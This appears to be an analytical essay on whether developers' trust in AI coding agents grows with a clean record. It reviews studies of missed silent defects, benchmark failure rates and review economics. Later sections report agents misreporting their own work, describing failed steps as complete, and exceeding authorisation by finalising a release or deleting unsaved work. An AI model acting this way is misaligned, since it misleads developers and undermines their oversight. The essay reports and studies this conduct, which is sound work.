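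The two groups also faced different tasks, though they had two in common. Across the whole study, participants fixed 75% of the silent defects in the billing task and 8% of those in the class-schedule task, so a group with harder tasks could do much worse for that reason alone. The difference between the groups remained after adjusting for each task's average difficulty, but each difficulty estimate is based on only 11 or 12 attempts. Task order could also matter, because each round had three tasks and a silent defect that came after both a visible failure and a correct solution was always last, when participants may have been tired or keen to finish.

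Fading alertness doesn't seem to explain the pattern either, because detection should then have fallen back to around 39%, the rate before a visible failure, not to 9.1%. A single success by the agent would have had to make people much less watchful than they were at the beginning. If the true detection rate were still 39% and the tasks were independent, participants would have about a 3.5% chance of catching at most one defect in 11 tasks. That chance is higher if a person who misses one defect is also likely to miss the next, as seems probable when six people did all 11 tasks.

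### Assigning the clean record at random

Neither experiment randomly assigned the length of the agent's clean record, and no published experiment with a coding agent appears to have done so. Anthropic's study tests whether people notice an obvious danger among routine requests, but those who had seen fifty prompts may have differed in other ways from those who had seen five. *Looks Fine to Me* compares a fault that gives no outward sign with one that does, but participants could see at most a few short tasks of apparently good work in a row, far less than a developer sees in a week.

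In a randomised experiment by Singh and colleagues, summarised by Rahman and colleagues, 385 developers decided whether to accept code revisions labelled as the work of a human or an AI. The label had no clear effect, but developers accepted more of the incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. Earlier experiments did find some effects of such labels. However, the labels only identify the author as human or AI, without showing how well that author has done before.

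In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had fifty specialists in causal inference analyse data with a coding agent. At each of several decisions, the agent favoured one of two defensible options, selected at random. On the analytical decisions, the specialists chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Both options were reasonable, so following the agent did not mean missing a fault. But the result shows that an agent can strongly influence experts within a single task, without a long record of success on that work.

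*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) comes closer, because it varied how many AI errors people saw. It measured their later use of the AI by how much they bid, which indicates their desire to rely on it but not whether they would have noticed another error.

Planting faults during ordinary work is practical. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026) covers 2,636 sessions in which students worked with AI-generated code, some of which contained small bugs that the researchers had added. *To Tab or Not to Tab* (2026) tested students' attention by mixing ordinary code suggestions with ones that didn't fit their immediate goal. A company could do something similar in code review, as long as it removed every planted fault before the code went into use.

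To measure the effect of a clean record, researchers could randomly assign developers to review 5, 20 or 80 sound changes and then show all of them the same faulty one. The developers who reviewed 80 would also be the most tired, so researchers could tell half of that group, just before the faulty change, that a different agent had written it. Reviewers who had been relying on the first agent's record should then read more closely, while those who were just tired would probably still miss the fault. Any announcement might briefly make reviewers more alert, so the other half should get one too, about something unrelated to the agent.

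## What developers report about trust over time

Logs and experiments record what people approved and which faults they missed, but not why they stopped looking. In interviews and surveys, some people say they check less because the AI has done well, but trust doesn't reliably grow with use.

### Handing work over after a good start

Before their experiment with silent defects, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI: four undergraduates, four graduate students and four working professionals. They asked each person to recall times they had accepted or acted on AI output without evaluating it carefully.

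One professional examined the system's work at first and then decided to stop checking it: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Others gave reasons for checking less that were unrelated to the AI's record. A graduate student checked less when in a hurry, and another professional readily accepted output for low-stakes tasks but would not use it directly for important ones.

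Some knew they weren't checking the AI's output carefully enough. One undergraduate called it "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness. A graduate student said that when really busy, "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly". Another noticed only after the AI cited a nonexistent article, and took this as a reminder to verify more.

So people describe both choosing to check less and losing attention, and the first professional's account suggests that the choice can lead to the loss of attention. A reviewer may sensibly decide to stop reading the shop agent's help-page changes, then stop thinking about its work and fail to notice when a change touches payments.

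Dissanayake and colleagues asked for such episodes, so the interviews can't show how common they are. The interviews also covered writing, learning and searching for information as well as programming. People can only recall lapses they eventually noticed. Anyone who looks for a missing article will find that it's missing, but a reviewer may never notice a silent defect and so may never realize they skipped a check.

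### Three weeks with Copilot

In *Dear Diary*, Butler, Suh and colleagues (2024) tested whether using an AI coding tool changes what developers think of it. In a randomised trial at a large multinational software company, engineers with little or no experience of GitHub Copilot either started using it or continued without it for three weeks. The final analysis included 35 new users, 29 people in the control group and 42 who had already been using Copilot.

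| Statement | New users' average agreement before | After three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| I like using AI coding tools | 2.72 | 3.61 |
| AI coding tools are useful | 2.93 | 3.51 |
| AI coding tools generate correct code | 2.71 | 3.00 |

The first two increases were statistically significant, and the third fell just short (p = 0.051). Trust in the tools did not change significantly. The survey before the trial showed a similar pattern. Of the respondents who had used Copilot, 86% found AI coding tools useful, compared with 44% of the rest, but only about 20% of each group trusted the code.

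The trial was too small to rule out a modest rise in trust. If answers about trust varied as much as those about correctness, a rise of 0.29 points would also have missed statistical significance. The new users also had little time to build up a record with the tools. Participants with access to AI tools reported using them in only 56% of their daily diaries, which would be about eight working days.

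Reviewers also have no reason to trust a tool more if it performs as they expected. A reviewer who starts from the Beta(1, 9) prior and finds ten faults in the next hundred changes ends with an estimated fault rate of 11/110, the same 10% they started with. Butler and colleagues' participants complained that Copilot wrote code that looked correct but wasn't, so their unchanged trust may have been well calibrated. The trial can't show how developers respond to today's agents, which fail less often.

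### Six months with changing tools

Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, surveyed professional engineers in October 2024 and again in April 2025, and 95 completed both questionnaires. Participants rated whether they spent more or less time on six tasks when using AI, from 1 (much less) to 5 (much more).

Vella and Blincoe then subtracted the average rating for designing, writing and refactoring code from that for reviewing, testing and debugging. The difference grew from 0.26 to 0.53, so the balance of work shifted toward verification. Neither average changed significantly by itself, nor did the rating for reviewing, which rose from 2.93 to 3.16. The shift therefore came partly from developers spending less time creating code.

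Developers can spend more time on verification without giving each change more scrutiny. If an engineer used to review four changes in an hour and now reviews nine in ninety minutes, the time per change has fallen from 15 minutes to 10.

In their written answers, engineers described their trust changing in both directions. One said that six months earlier they had used the tools "a lot more cautiously with a lot more fact checking". Another was spending more time asking whether AI-written code was correct, maintainable and secure. Vella and Blincoe describe adjusting trust as a continuing part of the job. They didn't measure trust numerically, so they can't say how many engineers came to trust the tools more and how many came to trust them less.

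The engineers' main concerns changed as well. The share who chose code quality fell from 44% to 36%, while the share who chose maintainability rose from 3% to 19%. Only the change for maintainability was statistically significant. Engineers may have become less worried about whether the code works now and more worried about how hard it will be to maintain, and a record of successful merges is weak evidence of maintainability.

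Over the six months between the questionnaires, 82% of the engineers also changed which AI tools they used, and the average number of tools per person grew from 1.9 to 2.9. Stack Overflow's *Developers are attached to tools because tools encode trust* (2026) compares AI tools to a kitchen knife whose shape, weight and edge keep changing, so the cook has to relearn it every time. Developers whose tools keep changing can hardly build up a long record with any one of them.

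### Annual surveys

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveys tens of thousands of developers every year. The share using AI tools grew from 62% in 2024 to 79% in 2025 (Stack Overflow, *Getting ready for 2026 results*, 2026). Over the same year, the share who trusted the tools' accuracy fell from 43% to 33% (Tech.co, *Survey*), and the share who distrusted it rose from 31% to 46% (The Letter Two, *Developer Confidence in AI Is Dropping, Even as Use Rises*, 2025).

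Different people answer the survey each year, so reported trust could fall without any individual losing trust. The fall therefore doesn't establish Tech.co's conclusion that developers trust AI less as they gain experience with it. Stack Overflow also says that adding a neutral answer in 2025 affected the comparison between years for students. But that answer should draw both people who trust AI and people who distrust it, so it can't easily explain why distrust rose by half.

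The respondents aren't a random sample either. Our World in Data points out that frequent users of Stack Overflow are more likely to see the survey. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 64% said they visit the site less for simple questions, which many now ask an AI. The developers who rely most on AI may therefore be increasingly likely to miss the survey, which would make developers as a whole look more distrustful of AI than they are.

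In 2026, Stack Overflow asked about trust differently. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) gives the answers of 14,304 people:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
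| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or I do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow adds up the four answers that express some trust and reports a huge increase, to more than 87%. But someone who trusts AI only for low-risk tasks could reasonably have said in 2025 that they distrusted its accuracy, so the figures from the two years can't show whether trust recovered.

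The new answers are more informative about when people rely on AI. Almost half chose the one about easy verification, while only 6.6% trust AI with important decisions. These conditions resemble the inspection rule, in which the effort of checking and the possible loss matter as much as the failure rate. But developers may think code is easy to verify when only its tests are easy to run, and silent defects pass those tests.

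### Trust and checking in the same person

*Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026) found almost no correlation between trust and checking among 153 chatbot users, most of them students. About 37% agreed that they generally trusted the chatbot's answers, and 67% said they double-checked information before acting on it. The correlation between the two was 0.01 (95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.17). It would be negative if people who trusted the chatbot more checked it less. Pyae concludes that frequent users check routinely, whether or not they trust the chatbot.

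This result is uncertain. When Pyae removed five people who had given the same response to all ten rating questions, the correlation became −0.12, with an interval from −0.28 to 0.04. These figures are consistent with a modest tendency for people with more trust to check less. Pyae also measured trust and checking with only one question each, and such rough measures tend to hide weak relationships. In Bagheri and Jamieson's gauge experiment, which used eye tracking, people who trusted the automation more did look at it less often.

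Comparing different developers can also hide what happens to each of them. Suppose one developer checks 90% of an agent's changes at first and 70% after coming to trust it, while another goes from 40% to 20%. Both check less as their trust grows. But if researchers survey the first developer after that drop and the second before it, the more trusting developer will be checking more of the changes (70%) than the less trusting one (40%).

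*From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) looked at experience instead of trust. It surveyed 162 people who do "vibe coding", which means describing software to an AI in ordinary language and judging the result mainly by running it. A third were professional developers, a third were novices and a third had no programming background.

The survey found no clear link between how long people had been vibe coding and how often they checked the code. The odds ratio for checking more often was 1.01 per step on a five-step scale of duration, where 1 means no difference (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.18). That interval allows the odds to fall by almost half or nearly double between the newest and longest-standing users, so the survey is only weak evidence that long use leaves checking unchanged.

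People who spent more time coding without AI checked more often, with an odds ratio of 1.15 per step (1.01 to 1.31). They may understand the code better, or they may be more careful people. The result matches the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, in which Python skill predicted who fixed silent defects, while experience with agents did not. Developers who hand over most of their coding may gradually lose the practice that makes their checks useful. One graduate student interviewed said "my coding skills are getting rusty because I generate everything from AI".

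### What people count as checking

Fawzy and colleagues surveyed professional developers, and about 45% said they always checked AI-generated code before using it. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) surveyed 116 people, and only 25% said they thoroughly read every line before running it. Both figures could be true of the same group, because people can check code without reading it.

*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) sorted scientists' descriptions of how they had checked AI-written code. About 53% described running it and seeing no errors, 19% described reading it, and 3% mentioned a set of tests. The shop's developer could run the discount fix once with a single code and honestly report having checked it, without discovering that it rejects orders with two codes.

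People also use rating scales differently. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants rated their checking as more thorough on tasks where they spent longer than they usually did. But participants who generally rated themselves higher did not spend measurably longer or run the code measurably more often than the others. A decline in scrutiny could therefore show up in one developer's ratings over several months, but differences between developers' ratings may reflect only how generously they rate themselves.

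Participants in that experiment were also very confident about most of the defects they missed, so asking reviewers how sure they are wouldn't uncover the problem. Fawzy and colleagues warn that people may overstate how carefully they check, so admissions of skipped checks are more believable than claims of careful checking, though neither shows how many defects got through.

### Relying more without trusting more

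In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, 99.1% of respondents had accepted AI-written code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug, and 78.5% had done so more than once or twice. Yet three-quarters of respondents don't thoroughly read every line. They know from experience that the code can be wrong, so trust in its correctness is unlikely to fully explain why they don't read it more carefully.

A change in the mix of work, like a heavier workload, can lower the share of changes a developer checks without any rise in trust. Suppose the shop's developer gives the agent ten payment changes and ten help-page changes a month, and reads only the payment changes. As the agent proves useful, the developer also asks it for thirty small help-page improvements a month that nobody would otherwise have made. The share of changes they read drops from 50% to 20%, although they trust the agent as much as before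 and still read every payment change. In the 2026 survey, Stack Overflow found that 67% of developers who use AI in development use it to write code in areas they know well, but only 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot production systems.

A tool can also become more useful without becoming more reliable. Butler and colleagues' participants' satisfaction was slightly more closely related to liking the tools and finding them useful than to trusting them. One participant wrote that some suggestions had misled them but had still helped them think about the problem differently.

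Other people rely on code because they can't check it properly. One participant in the silent-defect experiment understood the expected output but not all of the code, so they accepted the code and ran the tests. In the $2,000 example, a reviewer who would catch only 10% of an untried agent's faults prevents an average of $20 in losses with each $50 inspection. That reviewer is right not to spend half an hour reading, but the fault is still just as likely and just as expensive, so the change should go to someone who understands the code.

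## How often and how predictably coding agents fail

When developers read less of an agent's code, their risk depends on how often the code is wrong and how well the agent's past work predicts its next change. Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of programming tasks that researchers grade with tests the agent can't see. Records of real sessions provide further evidence, but they include only failures that someone noticed.

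### Faults in work that looks finished

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tested ten recent models on programming requests drawn from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. The agent submitted each change as finished, and hidden tests then checked it. The models failed about 5% of requests given one at a time. In chains of twenty requests, each building on the code the agent had left behind, they failed 16% to 34%, depending on the model. The 10% starting estimate for the shop's untried agent falls between the single-request and chained failure rates.

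An AI model re-examined 1,733 doubtful failures and attributed 795 of them, about a sixth of all 4,787 failures, to the tests rather than the agents. OpenAI describes the same problem in other coding benchmarks, where tests taken from a pull request can be too strict because their author wrote them to check one particular change.

Other studies start with changes that had already passed some tests and count how many fail a further check. *SWE-Gate* (2026) checks whether a fix respects constraints beyond solving the reported problem. *FeatureArc* (2026) compares the agents' own final tests with hidden ones. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, had four open-source maintainers review 265 AI-written changes that had passed a benchmark's tests, without telling them who wrote the code. In *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 212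 tasks in which a human author's change contained a defect that someone later fixed, and checked whether agents given the same task avoided the defect.

| Study | What the change had passed | What it then failed | Share failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SWE-Gate* | Tests of the requested fix | Tests of other constraints | 34% |
| *FeatureArc* | The agent's own final tests | Hidden tests of the feature | 47% |
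| METR | The benchmark's tests | A maintainer's review | about half, after adjustment |
| Patel and colleagues | Tests of the requested change | Tests for the later defect | about 76% |

These percentages can't be averaged, because each study counts something different. The maintainers in METR's study sometimes objected only to the quality of the code. They also accepted 68% of a sample of human-written changes that the projects had merged, and METR adjusted its figure for this. The newest model METR tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current agents may do better.

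A maintainer may reject a change even if it has no fault that matters to users. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from Cognition in which one solution prints exactly the right warning but still fails. Its code assumes that warnings will always go to the same place, which could cause trouble if someone changes that later. A maintainer can reasonably object to this assumption even though no customer would notice it.

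The 76% comes from tasks that Patel and colleagues chose because a person had already made a mistake on them, so the rate on ordinary tasks should be much lower. But an AI model classed 129 of the 212 defects as major or critical, and most of them produced a wrong result without raising an error. In one case, a contributor to the testing tool Pytest changed how it recognises virtual environments, the separate folders in which Python projects keep their packages. The change passed its tests and a review. Within 23 days, users of the package manager conda were reporting that Pytest had begun collecting test files from installed packages.

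In half of the 212 cases, the fix came at least 88 days after the original change. A reviewer who considers last month's merges clean may therefore be judging them too early.

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 real sessions with coding agents and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. About 23% of these involved an agent misreporting its own work, for example by describing a feature as working when it wasn't. The count leaves out defects that developers didn't notice.

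*SWE-chat* (2026) reports more favourable results. An AI model rated 87.5% of its sessions at 50 or more for success, and the paper takes this to mean that agents generally do what users ask. But a model that reads only the transcript will probably miss a silent defect for the same reason the user did.

### Ninety-five routine changes and five to payments

Suppose that 95 of the shop agent's first 100 changes are routine and five touch payments or permissions, and that 0.5% of routine changes contain a fault that matters, compared with 15% of changes to payments and permissions. The chance that all 100 are sound is 0.995⁹⁵ × 0.85⁵, or about 28%, so more than one in four reviewers in this position would see a perfect record even if they caught every fault.

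A reviewer who pools all 100 clean changes and applies the updating formula used earlier estimates the failure rate at 1/110, or 0.9%. This is close to the agent's true average of 1.2%, but the next payment change is about sixteen times as likely to be faulty as the reviewer thinks.

A reviewer who keeps separate counts estimates the chance of a fault at 1/105 for routine changes and 1/15, or 6.7%, for changes to payments and permissions. The 95 routine changes don't affect the payment estimate, and the five clean payment changes lower it only from 10% to 6.7%. If a fault would cost $2,000, the $50 inspection pays for itself when the chance of a fault is above 4.2%, so this reviewer reads the next payment change, while a reviewer with a pooled count skips it.

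Keeping completely separate counts for each kind of work ignores useful evidence if an agent that is good at one kind is usually good at others. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) tested nine models on 69 long tasks of several kinds, each with 5 to 15 steps. The table shows how often three of the models got every step of a task right.

| | Making code faster | Adding features | Following a new version of a standard or tool | Moving old software to newer frameworks |
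|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45.8% | 8.3% | 1.3% | 17.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34.7% | 12.5% | 8.8% | 19.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.6% | 5.6% | 2.5% | 17.3% |

Fable 5.1 did best at making code faster, while GPT-6 Astra did best at moving old software to newer frameworks. A reviewer therefore can't assume that work one agent handles well is safe to leave to another. Each kind of work had at most 20 tasks, so the percentages are rough, but a gap as wide as 45.8% to 1.3% is too large to ignore.

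*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recommends giving an agent more authority over one class of action at a time, without using evidence from one class to justify authority over another. A hundred harmless file edits would not count when a team decides whether the agent may release software. This rule is sensible where a fault would do serious damage. But for help pages and product descriptions, the shop's reviewer can reasonably treat a good record on one as evidence about the other.

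### Repeats and close variants

A model can succeed at one task and fail at another that looks nearly identical. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on questions that most people find easy, such as counting the objects in a picture. The questions came in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but their average chance of answering all four variants correctly four times each was only 86%.

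If each try had an independent 97% chance of being right, a model would get all sixteen right about 61% of the time. The real figure is higher because failures cluster on particular questions, which a model tends to get wrong repeatedly. They cluster very little by family, however. When one of the twelve best models failed anywhere in a family, it usually failed on just one variant and got the other three right every time.

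The difficult variant isn't obvious beforehand. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, although the researchers had checked that all four variants followed the same logic. If coding tasks are similar, an agent could correctly change how prices are rounded on three of the shop's pages and get the fourth wrong, and a reviewer might see no reason to check the fourth more closely.

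These weren't coding tasks, and 73% of the wrong answers concerned visual perception. Kelly and colleagues also used only questions that at least one earlier model had failed. The percentages therefore can't be applied to pull requests. But the study shows that a high average success rate can hide specific failures that testing on close variants doesn't reveal.

### Mistakes underneath later work

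Cuadron and Gupta found that an agent does worse when it builds on an uncorrected mistake. They had three models continue from code containing such a mistake, then attempt the same requests on the developers' original code. The results contradict the assumption in the earlier calculations that an agent fails equally often however closely people review it.

| | Next request failed, on the developers' code | Next request failed, on an uncorrected mistake |
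|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 13.1% | 21.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 13.5% | 28.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 5.6% | 25.0% |

The difference for Fable 5 could be due to chance, but the differences for the other two are clearer. Who wrote the earlier code mattered much less. When the agents' own earlier changes had all passed the hidden tests, they completed the next request nearly as often as they did on human-written code.

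Even a brief correction helped. In tests of five models, Cuadron and Gupta responded to each mistake by telling the agent only that verification had failed and giving it one attempt at a repair. The models repaired 29% to 45% of the mistakes. After a successful repair, they failed the next request 3% to 12% of the time, compared with 23% to 31% after an unsuccessful one. Part of that gap may arise because the mistakes that were easy to repair were also less harmful.

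An agent that earned a clean record under close review can therefore look more reliable than it will be without that review. At a 5% failure rate, the $50 inspection prevents an average of $60 in losses in the $2,000 case, so it is barely worth making. If unchecked mistakes raise the rate to 25%, the same inspection prevents an average of $300 in losses, so a reviewer who has stopped checking should start again.

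Failures also cluster in other data. In Zeng and colleagues' tasks, agents passed 70.2% of the steps that followed a passed step, but only 14.1% of those that followed a failed one. Some of that difference comes from harder tasks and weaker models, and most of the tests also rechecked earlier behaviour. Tang and colleagues studied real sessions and found trouble in 51.9% of those that followed a troubled session in the same project, compared with 33.6% of the rest.

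Because failures cluster, a clean record is weaker evidence of reliability, but noticing one failure can help a reviewer find others. If the shop's reviewer finds a fault in one discount change, the other changes the agent made to the same code that week are worth checking again, even if the reviewer has already approved them.

### New models and new settings

Newer models fail less. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026, Opus 5 in July and Opus 5.5 in September. In Cuadron and Gupta's chains, the share of requests these models failed fell from 34% to 19% to 16%. The share of runs in which the agent broke something that had worked fell from 42% to 23%. A developer who reviewed agents' code somewhat less closely over that summer may have been responding to a real improvement.

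The rapid releases also leave little time to build a record with any one model. A reviewer who receives ten changes a week would see only about 80 from each model before the next arrived. By the rule of three, 80 clean changes are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 3.7%. No model would last long enough to provide the 2,400 clean changes needed in the $200,000 case. Since successors have tended to be better, it makes sense to carry over part of the old record, but not all of it.

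A better model may also fail in different ways. Tang and colleagues found that developers' objections per message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, but ignored instructions and inaccurate reports made up a growing share of those objections. A reviewer who has learned to look for broken code would need to pay more attention to whether the agent did what it reported.

The fall in objections could have causes other than better agents. Developers who check less find less to object to. Command-line tools also made up a larger share of sessions in later months, and developers objected less than half as often per message in those tools as in code editors.

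An agent's track record can become a much poorer guide to its reliability even when the model stays the same. Kelly and colleagues found that lowering the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low cut its score on their consistency measure from 80.5% to 63.1%. The score fell by 42 percentage points on mathematical and symbolic tasks but by only three on visual ones. If the shop's developer chose a lower setting to save money, the agent could become much less reliable at calculating discounts without getting noticeably worse at anything else.

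The program that runs the model can also affect how often an agent fails. Cuadron and Gupta tried four models in three other agent programs. They found no clear difference in seven of the twelve comparisons, but GLM-5.3-Flash completed 29 percentage points fewer chains in one of the programs. A reviewer who knows only which model wrote a change may not notice that the model's past record no longer applies.

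### Damage that is hard to undo

In 90.5% of the episodes of trouble in Tang and colleagues' sessions, the developer lost only time or confidence in the agent. In another 8.4%, the agent did damage that was easy to reverse. Only 11 of the 16,118 episodes involved damage that was hard to reverse. An AI model rated the severity and agreed with human experts only 64% of the time, so the true number could be quite different.

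Taken at face value, 11 such episodes in 20,574 sessions is about one in 1,900. If they were spread evenly, a developer with 750 sessions would have a 67% chance of having seen none. But if each episode cost $200,000, the average loss would be about $107 per session.

In most of the eleven rare cases, the agent went beyond what the developer had authorised. One agent finalised a release without confirmation, and another rewrote a project's history and deleted unsaved work. Nine of the eleven cases affected the state of the project or systems outside it, not just the code the agent was editing. Developers can often recognise such actions in advance, so they can require approval for releases and deletions while letting the agent edit files freely.

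Jarmak discusses a database incident in which the same failure could reach both the live data and the data needed to restore it. Jarmak points out that a warning in the agent's instructions would not have changed what the agent was able to damage. Even if such incidents are rare, they give teams a reason to keep backups where the agent can't reach them.

A single incident can't show how often agents cause such damage, because nobody counts the sessions in which an agent had the same access and did no harm. It also doesn't prove the person was wrong to rely on the agent, since even someone who follows the inspection rule will sometimes suffer a loss.

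### Foreseeing where agents fail

Selective checking works only if reviewers can tell which changes are more likely to be faulty. Cuadron and Gupta's results suggest that failures are far from random. On their first attempts, all ten models completed the same 16% of the 280 chains, and all ten failed another 16%. If the models had failed independently, fewer than one chain would have been expected in either group. Particular requests are evidently difficult. Most of them can be completed, since another model or another attempt nearly always succeeded when it started from correct code.

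It is harder to recognise a difficult request before seeing the results, but reviewers can know what kind of fault to expect. For every model, the most common first failure in a chain was breaking something that had worked before. In 1,111 of the 1,251 cases where an existing test broke, the test covered something from an earlier request in the same chain. Reviewers who read only the new lines may miss this kind of fault. After the discount fix, the shop's reviewer would benefit from trying a refund and a gift card, particularly if the agent had added those features earlier.

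The agent's own tests and reports are less helpful. In *FeatureArc*, changes passed the hidden tests 52.7% of the time when the agent's final tests had passed, barely more than the 50.4% for all changes. One reason is that an agent that misreads a request may write tests that confirm the misreading. Zeng and colleagues found that agents reported 52% of failed steps as complete without naming any problem. Claude Opus 5.5's reports were more informative than most. It failed 43% of all steps, but only 26% of the steps it reported as complete without reservations. A reviewer could sensibly use such a report to decide what to read first, but not to skip reading the code.

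A second AI model can't yet reliably replace the human reviewer either. Cuadron and Gupta had each of the ten models judge pairs of correct and faulty solutions. The models were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The Claude, GLM and Kimi models accepted 77% to 95% of the faulty solutions. The GPT models were stricter but rejected 41% to 58% of the correct solutions. At a company where an AI tool reviews most pull requests, its approval may do little to justify a quicker human review.

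Reviewers can prevent more defects when they can name the risk. Patel and colleagues found that models solved an average of 91.2% of the tasks when told about the defect that would otherwise have appeared later. Asking an agent to watch for unspecified problems helped less. It raised the share of tasks that Claude Opus 5 completed without the later defect by 11 percentage points, but such prompts often made agents worse at the original task. A developer who tells the shop's agent that an order may carry two different codes therefore has a good chance of getting a correct fix, and a much better chance than one who only asks it to be careful.
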